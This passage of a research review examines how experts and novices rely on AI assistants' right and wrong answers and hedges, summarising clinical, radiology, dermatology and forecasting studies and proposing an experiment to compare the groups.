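The loss in the puzzle experiment looks much larger, at about 37 points, but it comes from only 13 right placements, and the researchers present it as an observation about their data rather than a tested result. Across all right placements, acceptance fell by 18 points compared with the description alone, which could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Participants who didn't accept a placement may also have chosen to ask the AI to verify it instead of rejecting it. In a real exchange, they would have accepted some of those right placements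 after the AI's reply.

The chance to check an answer may explain some of the difference between the two experiments. Someone who doubts a correct medical answer can follow a link, find that the answer was right and accept it. Participants in the puzzle experiment had only the description, so if they doubted a correct placement, they could resolve the doubt only by asking for more information.

The other experiments don't show how often people accept right answers that are hedged. Poelitz and colleagues put no hedges on right placements in the version that used the true answers, so that version's 73.7% acceptance rate doesn't cover hedged right answers. Participants accepted slightly fewer right placements than with the description alone, but the difference could be due to chance. Song's summary of the Codenames experiment doesn't report how often players accepted right suggestions at each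 level of uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues found that people believed "not sure" answers less, but didn't report how often people accepted right answers with and without those words. The smaller shifts after hedged responses in Wu and colleagues' experiment suggest that hedges make people less willing to adopt right answers, but those averages also include opinions, which have no right answer.

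None of these results shows whether novices lose more right answers than experts do. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most laypeople couldn't answer, so most of their participants were probably novices on those questions. But they asked participants about their education and experience with language models, not about medical training, so a nurse's answers would be averaged with everyone else's.

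The two experiments in the table also used AIs that were right half of the time or less. People had good reason to doubt those answers, and it was reasonable to miss a few right ones in order to avoid wrong ones. When an assistant is usually right, people have more right answers to miss. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, whose AI was right 70% of the time but gave some participants confidence scores averaging 60%. Those participants switched to its right answers less often than people who saw well-calibrated scores, and were no better at avoiding its wrong answers. If readers react to verbal hedges as those participants did to percentages, an accurate assistant that hedges too much would lead them to miss right answers and do little to protect them from wrong ones.

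## How domain experts respond to an assistant's answers and their apparent certainty

Trials with professionals usually vary whether an AI's advice is right, what evidence comes with it, or whether there is any advice at all, but they seldom vary how sure it sounds. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes two typical trials. In one, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, and median reasoning scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. In the other, 92 physicians made decisions about managing patients, and GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. Neither trial shows what the physicians would have done if GPT-4 had expressed more doubt.

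In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases, NEJM Clinician reports. Some got error-free suggestions, and others got suggestions with serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted. The physicians who got the flawed suggestions reasoned significantly worse, despite their training.

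Experiments that give physicians, lawyers or programmers the same AI answer with and without a hedge are hard to find. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) is about how clinicians edit hedges in AI-drafted notes of their consultations, but these edits are a poor guide to how much clinicians rely on what the AI writes. According to the paper, readers may mistake unexplained uncertainty for indecision or poor care, so a doctor might delete a hedge to protect her reputation even though she shares the doubt.

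### An AI that defers to the clinician

The closest experiment tested an AI that withheld its doubtful answers and told users when it did. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, asked 259 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause it, alone or together, and the AI scored the likelihood of each from 0 to 100.

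The AI made 135 predictions about 45 patients. The researchers picked out 28 with an average accuracy of 10%, compared with 91% for the rest. One group of clinicians saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those 28. All the clinicians had first judged three patients without AI as a baseline. The figures below cover only the 28 conditions with bad predictions.

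| | No AI | Bad prediction shown | "The model defers to you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Diagnosed a condition that was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed a condition that was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Rated difficulty of the case (1–4) | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

The bad predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by ten points. They would have lowered it by about as much if clinicians had copied the AI in 18% of these decisions and ignored it in the rest, so clinicians resisted most of the bad advice.

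The message restored most of the lost accuracy, but clinicians still missed more conditions that were present than they did in the baseline cases without AI. The increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but missed treatments rose by a statistically significant 35% relative to the baseline. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had been required to confirm beforehand that they understood it expressed no opinion. Alternatively, the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. The baseline cases always came first, so practice or fatigue could also explain some of the difference.

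Unlike this message, a hedge still gives an answer. A physician who reads "I'm not sure, but it looks like pneumonia" has a suggestion to weigh, whereas "the model defers to you" leaves her with only her own judgement. The researchers also used their knowledge of the AI's errors to decide when it should defer, and real hedges match errors much less closely. Still, the experiment shows that professionals may read more into an admission of uncertainty than its designers intended.

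Length of training seemed to matter too. Bad predictions lowered accuracy by 6 points among physicians and by 21 among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, whose medical training is shorter. The deferral message recovered 4 points for physicians and 15 for the other group. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for significance because the groups were too small.

A numerical warning has also helped physicians. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, which resembles a general disclaimer. They also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on the average of three other language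 models' ratings. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is evidence that experts can benefit from a signal about how much to trust a particular answer, although the trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the benchmark figure. The signal also came from models other than ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's own wording might have been a worse guide to its mistakes.

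### Citations as a sign of reliability

Physicians may also judge an answer by the evidence that comes with it. Barone and colleagues distinguish expressed certainty, which is how strongly a statement presents its conclusion, from evidential support. The experiment by Chanda and colleagues concerns only evidential support, because their system, CORA, answered with the letter of a multiple-choice option and had no wording of its own that could sound sure or unsure. CORA searched dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and it gave passages from these sources along with the letter.

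Each of the 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone. After seeing CORA's choice, they judged whether each passage supported it, then kept or changed their own answer. Across the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%, so the physicians were much more likely to replace a wrong answer with a right one than to abandon a right answer when CORA was wrong. These results depended heavily on whether they thought the passages supported CORA's choice.

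| Physician's view of the passages | RAIR: adopted right advice | RSR: resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |
| None supported the answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

When physicians thought a passage supported CORA's answer, they switched to that answer in 77% of cases where it was right and gave up their own right answer in 65% of cases where it was wrong. This 12-point gap is much smaller than the overall gap of 29 points. Apparent support seems to have persuaded physicians almost as often when CORA's answer was wrong, so experts too can be misled by a sign of reliability.

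Finding a supporting passage was still a useful sign on average. When a majority of the physicians who rated a question found at least one, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found none. But a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues argue that physicians did not reliably notice when this happened.

Physicians resisted unsupported wrong advice 92% of the time, but they also rejected 33 of the 50 right answers that seemed to lack support. If they had accepted CORA's answer in all 75 of these disagreements, they would have got 50 right instead of 40. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of all decisions, so a physician who accepted every answer would have outscored the average physician who used judgement. Experts, like novices, may reject too many right answers when something about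 them seems doubtful.

These results are only associations, because the researchers didn't assign supportive passages at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, despite instructions to keep the two judgements separate. The results on resistance come from only 48 decisions, and the true rate of resistance to wrong advice that appeared supported could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. Nobody saw CORA's answers without passages, so the study can't show how much the passages contributed. Some physicians might also have corrected their answers just by thinking about the question again.

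### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Dermatologists in an earlier study were much harder to persuade. For *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) recruited 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years' experience, most of them through the German professional association. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" (0) to "definitely malign" (100), saw a simulated AI's rating, and could then change their own.

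The researchers told participants that the AI was 80% accurate but did not explain its ratings. They placed its slider at random between 15 and 25 points from one end of the scale, so it always looked fairly sure and its apparent certainty was unrelated to whether it was right.

When dermatologists were initially wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 10.0%. They kept their own right answer in 487 of the 569 cases where the AI was wrong, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 85.6%. Their accuracy rose by just one percentage point, to about 65%, although always following the AI would have raised it to 79%.

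Taken literally, these ratios mean that the dermatologists lost a right answer after wrong advice (14.4%) more often than they gained one after right advice (10.0%). The scoring may explain this, because only ratings above 60 counted as right for a malignant lesion. A dermatologist who moved from 65 to 58 after wrong advice lost a right answer while barely changing her mind, but one who started at 30 had to move more than 30 points to gain one. Küper and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the advice, and found slightly more movement towards right advice than wrong. On average, though, people moved only about a tenth of the way, so their reluctance wasn't just a product of the scoring.

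More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and relied on it less. They were slightly better at resisting wrong advice but slightly less likely to adopt correct advice. Experience was not associated with accuracy. Without help, dermatologists with up to five years' experience were right 63.5% of the time, and those with more experience 64.1%. So, at least on these images, greater accuracy didn't justify the more experienced dermatologists' extra self-reliance. Participants also got no feedback during the task, so they had no easy way to discover that the AI was outperforming them.

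### Why dermatologists responded so differently

| | Chanda and colleagues | Küper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Written multiple-choice questions | Images of skin lesions |
| Form of advice | An option with source passages | A position on a slider |
| Physicians' accuracy alone | 70.8% | 63.9% |
| AI's accuracy | 87.5% | 79.2% |
| RAIR | 64.3% | 10.0% |
| RSR | 64.6% | 85.6% |

The AI's advantage was about 15 to 17 points in both studies, so it can't explain the contrast. The passages are a more likely reason, because physicians who disagreed with CORA could read them and might change their minds. The slider gave dermatologists only another opinion to consider.

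Apparent support can't be the whole explanation, though. Even when Chanda's physicians thought no passage supported CORA's answer, they adopted correct advice 34% of the time, more than three times as often as Küper's dermatologists did. Having to assess each passage may have made them reconsider the question, whether or not the passage convinced them.

The type of question probably matters as well. A written question may depend on a fact that a physician has forgotten but recognises when she sees the answer, whereas learning that an AI rates a lesion 83% likely to be malignant doesn't make the lesion look any different. Advice may have more influence when the decision is a matter of degree. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians changed a dose of fluid or of a blood-pressure drug in 105 of 228 simulated trials after seeing the AI's suggestion,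 and some of the changes they accepted were unsafe. But that study counted even small dose changes, whereas a small move of the slider usually made no difference to the dermatologists' scores.

The AIs also made different kinds of mistakes. Küper and colleagues chose the AI's errors at random, regardless of the lesion's difficulty. Some may have been on easy lesions, where a specialist would notice the mistake and might stop trusting the AI. CORA's mistakes were genuine, and many came with a passage that seemed to support them. This difference could explain why the dermatologists with the slider resisted wrong advice more often.

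Finally, Küper and colleagues collected their data in the summer of 2023, about three years before Chanda and colleagues did. Physicians may have become more willing to take an AI's advice in that time. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most, and neither tested whether a hedge would have changed how willing physicians were to switch.

### Answers that sound certain until challenged

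*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (Dreher, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how doctors experience an assistant's wording, based on interviews with 17 doctors in Germany who were training as general practitioners. All of them used AI, eight of them daily, most often for ideas about what a patient's condition might be.

Nine trainees described a false sense of security. An assistant would answer with apparent certainty even when the answer was incomplete or wrong, and would admit the problem only when they objected. A doctor therefore has to suspect a mistake before she gets a warning that the assistant could have given at the start by hedging. Nine trainees said they used their own medical knowledge to judge the answers, and one explained that to notice an error, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge." Twelve also compared answers with guidelines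 or other standard sources.

Their working conditions could make this harder. One trainee said that in a hospital she could call a senior physician, but in a practice she was more inclined to ask the AI. Seven thought that the breadth of general practice and the lack of colleagues nearby made it tempting to accept answers uncritically. Three admitted that AI had strongly influenced them. These recollections from a small group of volunteers can't show how often a confident tone led to a wrong decision.

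The trainees also felt reassured when the AI confirmed what they already thought, and clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* felt surer of their plans when AI information agreed with them. This reassurance may be unwarranted. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study in nephrology and obstetrics, an AI system significantly increased clinicians' confidence in their decisions but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

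A doctor's agreement with an AI is good evidence that a diagnosis is right only if the two tend to make different mistakes. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* provides a rare check on this. In some consultations, the AI made a diagnosis that the physician couldn't see. It was wrong in 47 of these, and in 19 of the 47 (40%) the physician independently made the same wrong diagnosis. When physicians could see the AI's wrong suggestion, they matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), an increase that could be due to chance. A leading question could make agreement even weaker evidence by prompting the assistant to repeat the doctor's own theory.

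Current models may encourage false security by making medical advice sound firmer than it is. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* examined GPT-5's answers about four European guidelines on colorectal endoscopy. The answers closely followed the guidelines whether the recommendation was strong or weak, and the paper warns of "certainty inflation", in which a weak recommendation sounds like a firm one. A specialist who knows the guideline may remember that the evidence is weak, but a general practitioner may not. Telling GPT-5 to match its wording to the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence improved its calibration.

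### Confidence outside one's own field

Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, argues that expertise becomes dangerous when experts answer questions just outside their field, as even narrow specialists sometimes have to. Experts learn to recognise familiar patterns quickly and have good reason to trust that ability in their own field. But a neighbouring field may use the same vocabulary and present similar-looking problems with different causes. An expert who recognises a familiar pattern there feels as sure as usual and therefore sees no need to check.

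According to Mars, thinking harder may not help an expert, because she will still reason with the models of her own field. A novice who finds the problem unfamiliar would be more cautious. Mars predicts that experts will do worse than novices when a resemblance between fields is misleading.

Mars's argument is theoretical and presents no new data. He notes, for example, that surgeons recommend surgery much more often than internists do for the same patients. This suggests that training shapes judgement, but it doesn't show that surgeons do worse than people with no medical training. The research he cites on transfer of learning also finds that skills carry over fairly often between closely related problems, so a specialist may well know more than a novice about a neighbouring field. She could still be too sure of herself there, which would be enough to affect how she uses an assistant's hedges.

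In the earlier worked example, overriding hedged answers helped the expert, who was right 75% of the time, and hurt the novice, who was right 55% of the time. If the expert's accuracy falls to 55% in a neighbouring field but she feels just as sure, she will override the assistant there and lose as much as the novice did.

Six of the trainees Dreher and colleagues interviewed said they took uncertain cases to colleagues or supervisors. That habit protects patients only when the doctor realises she is uncertain. If Mars is right, a specialist who has strayed into a neighbouring field often won't realise it, and a hedge from the assistant may be her only prompt to ask someone.

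## Novices and experts given the same advice

A few experiments have given experts and less expert people the same advice, allowing a comparison that studies of experts alone can't provide. Most were in medicine, where the less expert group is usually doctors from another specialty or doctors still in training. None of the experiments described below gave both groups the same answer with and without a verbal hedge. Peters and colleagues compared how scientists and laypeople rated hedged research claims, but their participants had no AI advice to accept or reject.

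### Right and wrong advice on chest X-rays

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each physician saw eight X-rays, each with a short description of the patient and a suggested diagnosis, then rated the advice and gave a final diagnosis. The advice was right for six patients and wrong for two, whom the researchers chose at random. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians it came from an AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist. The researchers did not vary how confident the advice sounded.

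The first two rows of the table are calculated from the study's published percentages.

| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis after right advice | about 90% | about 75% |
| Right diagnosis after wrong advice | about 50% | about 38% |
| Wrong both times after wrong advice | 28% | 42% |
| Right both times after wrong advice | 28% | 17% |

Wrong advice misled both radiologists and less specialised physicians. Gaube and colleagues concluded that physicians tended to agree with the advice, especially those with less expertise. But the less specialised physicians also made more mistakes when the advice was right. The difference between the first two rows roughly measures how much a diagnosis depended on the advice. It was about 40 points for radiologists and 38 for the others.

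The results would look similar if radiologists copied the advice 40% of the time and otherwise made their own diagnosis with 84% accuracy, while the less specialised physicians copied it 38% of the time and otherwise made their own with 61% accuracy. Real physicians don't decide so mechanically, but the example shows that the less specialised physicians may have failed more often because they were worse at reading X-rays, not because they trusted the advice more. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it had no group without advice and did not record what physicians thought before they saw the advice.

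Radiologists were better at judging the advice itself. They rated wrong advice about 1.0 points lower than right advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. Both groups were also less confident in wrong final diagnoses than in right ones. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a tool that communicated its uncertainty might prevent some errors when the physician already has doubts, but they did not test this.

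In a second experiment, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 222 physicians from the same specialties only correct advice. Some of the X-rays had marks showing where the suggested problem was. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 points among the less specialised physicians and by 3.4 points among radiologists, but only the first increase was statistically significant. This doesn't establish that the less specialised physicians gained more, because the increases differ by only about two points and the researchers reported no direct test of the difference.

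This experiment didn't vary expressed confidence either. Because all of the advice was right, anything that made it more persuasive could only help, as with the flat statements in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The same marks on wrong advice might have misled the physicians they helped here.

### Stated confidence and expertise

In 2022, another team reused the X-rays from the first experiment and also varied the AI's stated confidence. They recruited 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine in the United States. The simulated AI was again right on six cases and wrong on two. Each suggestion came with a confidence figure between 65% and 94%, which the researchers picked at random, so it was unrelated to whether the suggestion was right.

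Some participants saw a box around the suspicious area of the X-ray, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, the box led to more correct diagnoses than the comparison image, but only when the AI's confidence was high among the less specialised physicians, and only when it was low among radiologists.

The researchers suggest that the less specialised physicians were especially swayed by confident advice with a box, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of unconfident advice with only a comparison image. If so, both groups responded to the AI's confidence, but in different circumstances. This is some of the most direct evidence that expertise changes how people use expressed confidence, but the result only just reached significance (p = 0.04 after correction for multiple tests). The analysis also compares two kinds of explanation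 at each level of confidence, so it can't show whether either group followed confident advice more often.

When the AI's confidence percentage was high, the researchers also drew tighter boxes and chose more typical comparison images to make the AI realistic. A physician may therefore have responded to a precise box without paying attention to the number beside it.

Overreliance would show up after wrong advice, but physicians made only 429 diagnoses in that situation, of which 107 (25%) were right. The researchers could not tell whether the kind of explanation affected these diagnoses. As in the first X-ray experiment, radiologists judged the advice better than other physicians did. On a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated right advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice, compared with 0.39 points for the other physicians.

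### Clinicians in training and autism referrals

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested software that underlines signs of autism in a child's medical notes and suggests whether the child has autism. Eleven clinicians who had completed their medical training and ten who hadn't each reviewed four real cases, two with the software and two without, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. The software showed no probabilities, and the researchers did not vary how confident it seemed.

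Clinicians made the right decision in 62.5% of cases when the software's suggestion was right and in 40.0% when it was wrong. This difference could be due to chance, but the effect of a wrong suggestion differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.031).

| | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | No software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training completed | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
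| Still in training | 11 of 16 (69%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

Clinicians still in training did far better when the software was right than when it was wrong, while those who had finished training did slightly worse when it was right. In statistical terms, this is an interaction between training and the software's accuracy. Leroy and colleagues take it to mean that experience protects clinicians from wrong suggestions but can also lead them to dismiss right ones.

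The interaction depends on ten decisions about two children, though. If one of the four wrong decisions by clinicians in training had been correct, their accuracy after wrong suggestions would have been 25% instead of zero. The analysis also treated every decision as independent, although each clinician made two decisions with the software.

A further problem was that the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in one of the two cases saying that the child had autism, while the software suggested otherwise. Without the software, clinicians in training got this case right three times out of four, and those who had finished training got it wrong both times. With the software, those in training got it wrong both times, and those who had finished got it right twice out of four. A reversal like this can easily happen by chance in samples this small.

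The study also found little sign that correct suggestions helped the less experienced group. Their accuracy was 69% with a correct suggestion and 65% without the software, a difference of less than one decision in 16. These results give reason to worry about how trainees respond to wrong advice, but a larger study could easily find a much smaller gap between trainees and experienced clinicians.

### Forecasters with a careful or an overconfident assistant

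Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, varied an assistant's whole manner instead of a single number. They asked 991 people recruited online to make six forecasts, such as how many commercial flights would operate worldwide on the last day of 2023. Participants had to consult an assistant at least once and could use it as often as they liked.

For one group, the researchers instructed GPT-4 Turbo to start from how often similar events had happened, weigh the evidence on both sides and give a range of uncertainty. For another, they told it to take an extreme position, argue only for it and never admit uncertainty, while still appearing reasonable. A third group got a weaker model instructed not to make forecasts.

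The researchers measured how far each forecast was from the outcome, on a scale that makes the six questions comparable. Lower figures are better.

| | Weaker model | Careful assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average error without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Both GPT-4 Turbo assistants helped, and across all six questions the careful one wasn't reliably better than the overconfident one. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, distorted the comparison. The answer is an enormous number, and some participants may have confused it with the price of a bitcoin. The overconfident assistant happened to push people towards much larger numbers, which were closer to the truth. The careful assistant was better when the researchers excluded this question, but they decided to do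 so only after seeing the results.

The researchers measured skill by having participants estimate the probabilities of three other events and guess the average answer, then split them into a more skilled half and a less skilled half. Each assistant reduced errors by about the same amount in both halves, with differences of less than 0.01, so the experiment gives no sign that an overconfident assistant does more harm to less skilled people.

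But the test of skill was very short, and the half it classed as more skilled did not make reliably better forecasts on the main questions. The results are uncertain enough that the careful assistant's benefit could still differ between the two halves by about 0.12, over half of its average effect. General forecasting skill is also different from knowledge of a field, so someone good at estimating probabilities may know nothing about commercial flights.

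The overconfident instructions changed the assistant's accuracy as well as its wording. When the researchers asked each assistant for a forecast, the careful one was off by between 4% and 55%, and the overconfident one by between 13% and 471%. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore compared more accurate advice expressed with caution to less accurate advice expressed with certainty. They also didn't ask people to make a forecast before consulting the assistant, so nobody can tell who changed their mind.

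### Checking the content of an answer

Knowledge of the field could affect how much readers rely on an answer because it helps them judge whether the answer makes sense. In the first X-ray experiment, wrong advice was especially harmful when the real problem was behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where physicians often miss problems. Someone who knows to look there can find evidence against the advice, however confident it sounds.

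In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. Six of the answers were right and four were wrong. Students who also saw ChatGPT-5's explanations, and so had something to check, did much better than those who saw only the answers.

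| | Answer only | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted ChatGPT-5's right answers | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Found the right answer when ChatGPT-5 was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

The explanations helped students accept right answers and reject wrong ones. On visual puzzles, a language model's explanations did not improve accuracy beyond the answer alone. One possible reason is that a student can compare a verbal argument with a verbal question line by line, but it's harder to match a verbal explanation to a pattern of shapes. The two experiments also used different models, which could also explain the difference.

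Other students saw the probability that ChatGPT-5 gave to each option on the LSAT questions. Their accuracy was 47.0%, no better than with the answer alone. ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so its confidence did little to help students find the errors. The experiment did not compare experts with novices, but readers who understand an explanation can use it to find errors that the model's confidence does not reveal.

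If expertise works by helping people check content, experts should have a higher RAIR and a higher RSR than novices. A hedge would make little difference to experts when they can check the answer themselves, as the haematologist can with ibuprofen and warfarin, but it could matter more for a drug she half remembers.

### Confidence in one's own answer

Experts may also resist advice simply because they feel sure of themselves. They would then reject right advice as well as wrong advice, which would raise their RSR but lower their RAIR. The more experienced dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study showed this pattern, and so did the clinicians in the autism study who had finished their training, although the numbers there were tiny.

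In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues measured how strongly people's confidence in their first answer predicted whether they would switch. They had 27 master's students solve visual puzzles and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The students then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. In the 206 cases where the two answers differed, each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75).

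The odds are the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching, so a student with an 80% chance has odds of 4 to 1. One more point of confidence lowers the odds to 2.32 to 1, or a 70% chance, and a second point lowers the chance to 57%. In the study, students switched 81.8% of the time when their confidence was 1 and 35.9% when it was 5.

The analysis accounted for whether the AI and the student's first answer were right, so confident students didn't resist the AI just because they were more often right. Cohen and colleagues looked for this relationship only after collecting the data. They also did not manipulate confidence, so something else about the students or the puzzles might explain the relationship. They caution that resisting advice isn't the same as relying on it appropriately.

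To illustrate their caution, suppose a reader disagrees with an assistant on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of the two is right each time. The reader switches 82% of the time when unsure and 36% of the time when sure, as the students did at either end of the scale. The table shows how many the reader ends up getting right.

| Reader's first answers | Unsure of every answer | Sure of every answer |
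|---|---|---|
| 70 right, 30 wrong | 37 | 56 |
| 30 right, 70 wrong | 63 | 44 |

Self-confidence leads the first reader to about 18 more right answers and the second to about 18 fewer, so it helps only the reader whose confidence is justified. Neither reader shows any ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

A reader who knows which of their first answers to be sure of does much better. Suppose 50 of 100 first answers are right, and the reader is sure of exactly those 50 and unsure of the rest. The reader then keeps 32 of the right answers and replaces 41 of the wrong ones, for a total of 73. If the reader were sure of 50 answers chosen at random, the total would be 50. A reader can therefore have good discrimination without checking the assistant's answer, as long as they know when their own first answer is weak.

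Experts' confidence seems to be better justified in some studies than in others. In Gaube and colleagues' second experiment, radiologists were more accurate than the other physicians and 0.72 points more confident on a seven-point scale. In the autism study, clinicians who had finished their training were much more confident than the others (1.48 against 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 2) but only slightly more accurate (64% against 60%). If both groups treated their confidence as the students did, the radiologists would gain more from resisting advice than the autism clinicians.

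In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) reviews evidence from other studies that people who overestimate themselves make too little use of AI. In an experiment Koch also reviews, Ma and colleagues found that people whose self-confidence was better calibrated relied on AI more sensibly and performed better with it. A novice who knows how little he knows might therefore make better use of advice than an expert who overestimates herself.

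An assistant can also change how sure readers are of themselves. Koch reports that in a later experiment by Li and colleagues, people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed, even after the AI was gone. Feedback reduced the effect but did not remove it. A hedge might therefore make people doubt their own answer as well as the assistant's, which would cancel some of the hedge's effect on whether they switch answers. An experimenter who asks about self-confidence only after showing the assistant's answer cannot tell how sure readers were beforehand.

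### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would give novices and experts the same questions in the experts' field and use a short test to confirm what each person knows. Everyone would answer each question and rate their confidence before seeing the assistant's answer. The assistant would be right on some questions and wrong on others, and different participants would see versions of its answers that differed only in their hedges. This would avoid the problem in the forecasting experiment, where the overconfident assistant also gave worse advice.

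Hedged answers should be wrong more often than unhedged ones, as they would be if the hedges were useful. They would probably also be harder to judge, so comparing the two within one group of readers would mix the effect of the hedge with the effect of the question. Randomly assigning readers to three versions of the same assistant would solve this. Here is how the versions might look over 100 questions, using the assistant from the earlier worked example.

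| Version | Unhedged and right | Unhedged and wrong | Hedged and right | Hedged and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedges that track errors | 54 | 6 | 26 | 14 |
| Hedges placed at random | 48 | 12 | 32 | 8 |

Comparing the first two versions on the same questions would show how useful hedges affect readers. The third version has as many hedges, but they are placed at random and carry no information. If readers improved as much with random hedges as with useful ones, the useful hedges would have helped only by making readers more cautious. Readers would also need practice questions with feedback to learn how reliable the hedges are.

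The researchers would then compare how much experts' and novices' discrimination improved with useful hedges. To test whether novices lose right answers, they would look at the 26 right answers that are hedged in the second version but not the first. They would also need to check how many of the 40 hedged questions each group got right at first, to tell whether losing some right answers was worthwhile.

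The first answers and confidence ratings would help explain any difference between the groups. If experts and novices who were equally sure of their first answers responded to hedges in the same way, self-confidence would be a likely explanation. If experts were still better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, they would probably be checking the content. A stronger test would be to give some readers feedback on the accuracy of their practice answers, which could change their self-confidence without teaching them much about the subject.

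Percentage-point changes can be misleading when groups start from different rates of switching. Suppose a hedge halves the odds of switching for everyone. A novice who would switch 80% of the time without the hedge switches 67% of the time with it, a drop of 13 points. An expert goes from 10% to about 5%, a drop of about 5 points. The novice seems to react much more strongly, although the hedge changed the odds by the same proportion for both. Researchers should report the results in odds as well as percentage points.

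The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose hedges on wrong answers raise experts' RSR by 10 points more than they raise novices'. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need roughly 780 relevant decisions from each group with hedges and 780 without. A decision is relevant only if the reader was right at first and the assistant gave one of the wrong answers selected for a hedge. In a session of 40 questions, an expert who is right 75% of the time would make about four such decisions, and a novice who is right 55% of the time would make about three.

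That means about 190 experts and 250 novices for each version of the assistant, and more in practice because one person's decisions tend to be similar. Detecting a difference of 20 points would take only about a quarter as many people.

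## What readers check after a hedge

A patient who asks about taking ibuprofen with warfarin and reads "I'm not sure, but it seems the answer is no" can accept the answer, reject it or check it. A haematologist can check it from memory, but the patient needs a source and has to judge whether it supports the answer. That judgement can be hard even for specialists. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study often accepted wrong answers when the passages seemed to support them.

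Knowledge also affects whether people check at all. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a language model's answers, 51% said it depends and 11% said they never do. They were more likely to check when a mistake would matter more, when their own knowledge couldn't settle the question and when the answer seemed illogical. The last two reasons can have opposite effects on novices, who have more need to check but are less likely to notice that something looks wrong.

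The people Mei and colleagues interviewed preferred to check names, dates and numbers on the web, but they tended to ask the model itself about vague statements and unfamiliar terms. Someone who doesn't understand an answer may therefore end up checking it with the same model that wrote it.

### Replies to hedged answers in real conversations

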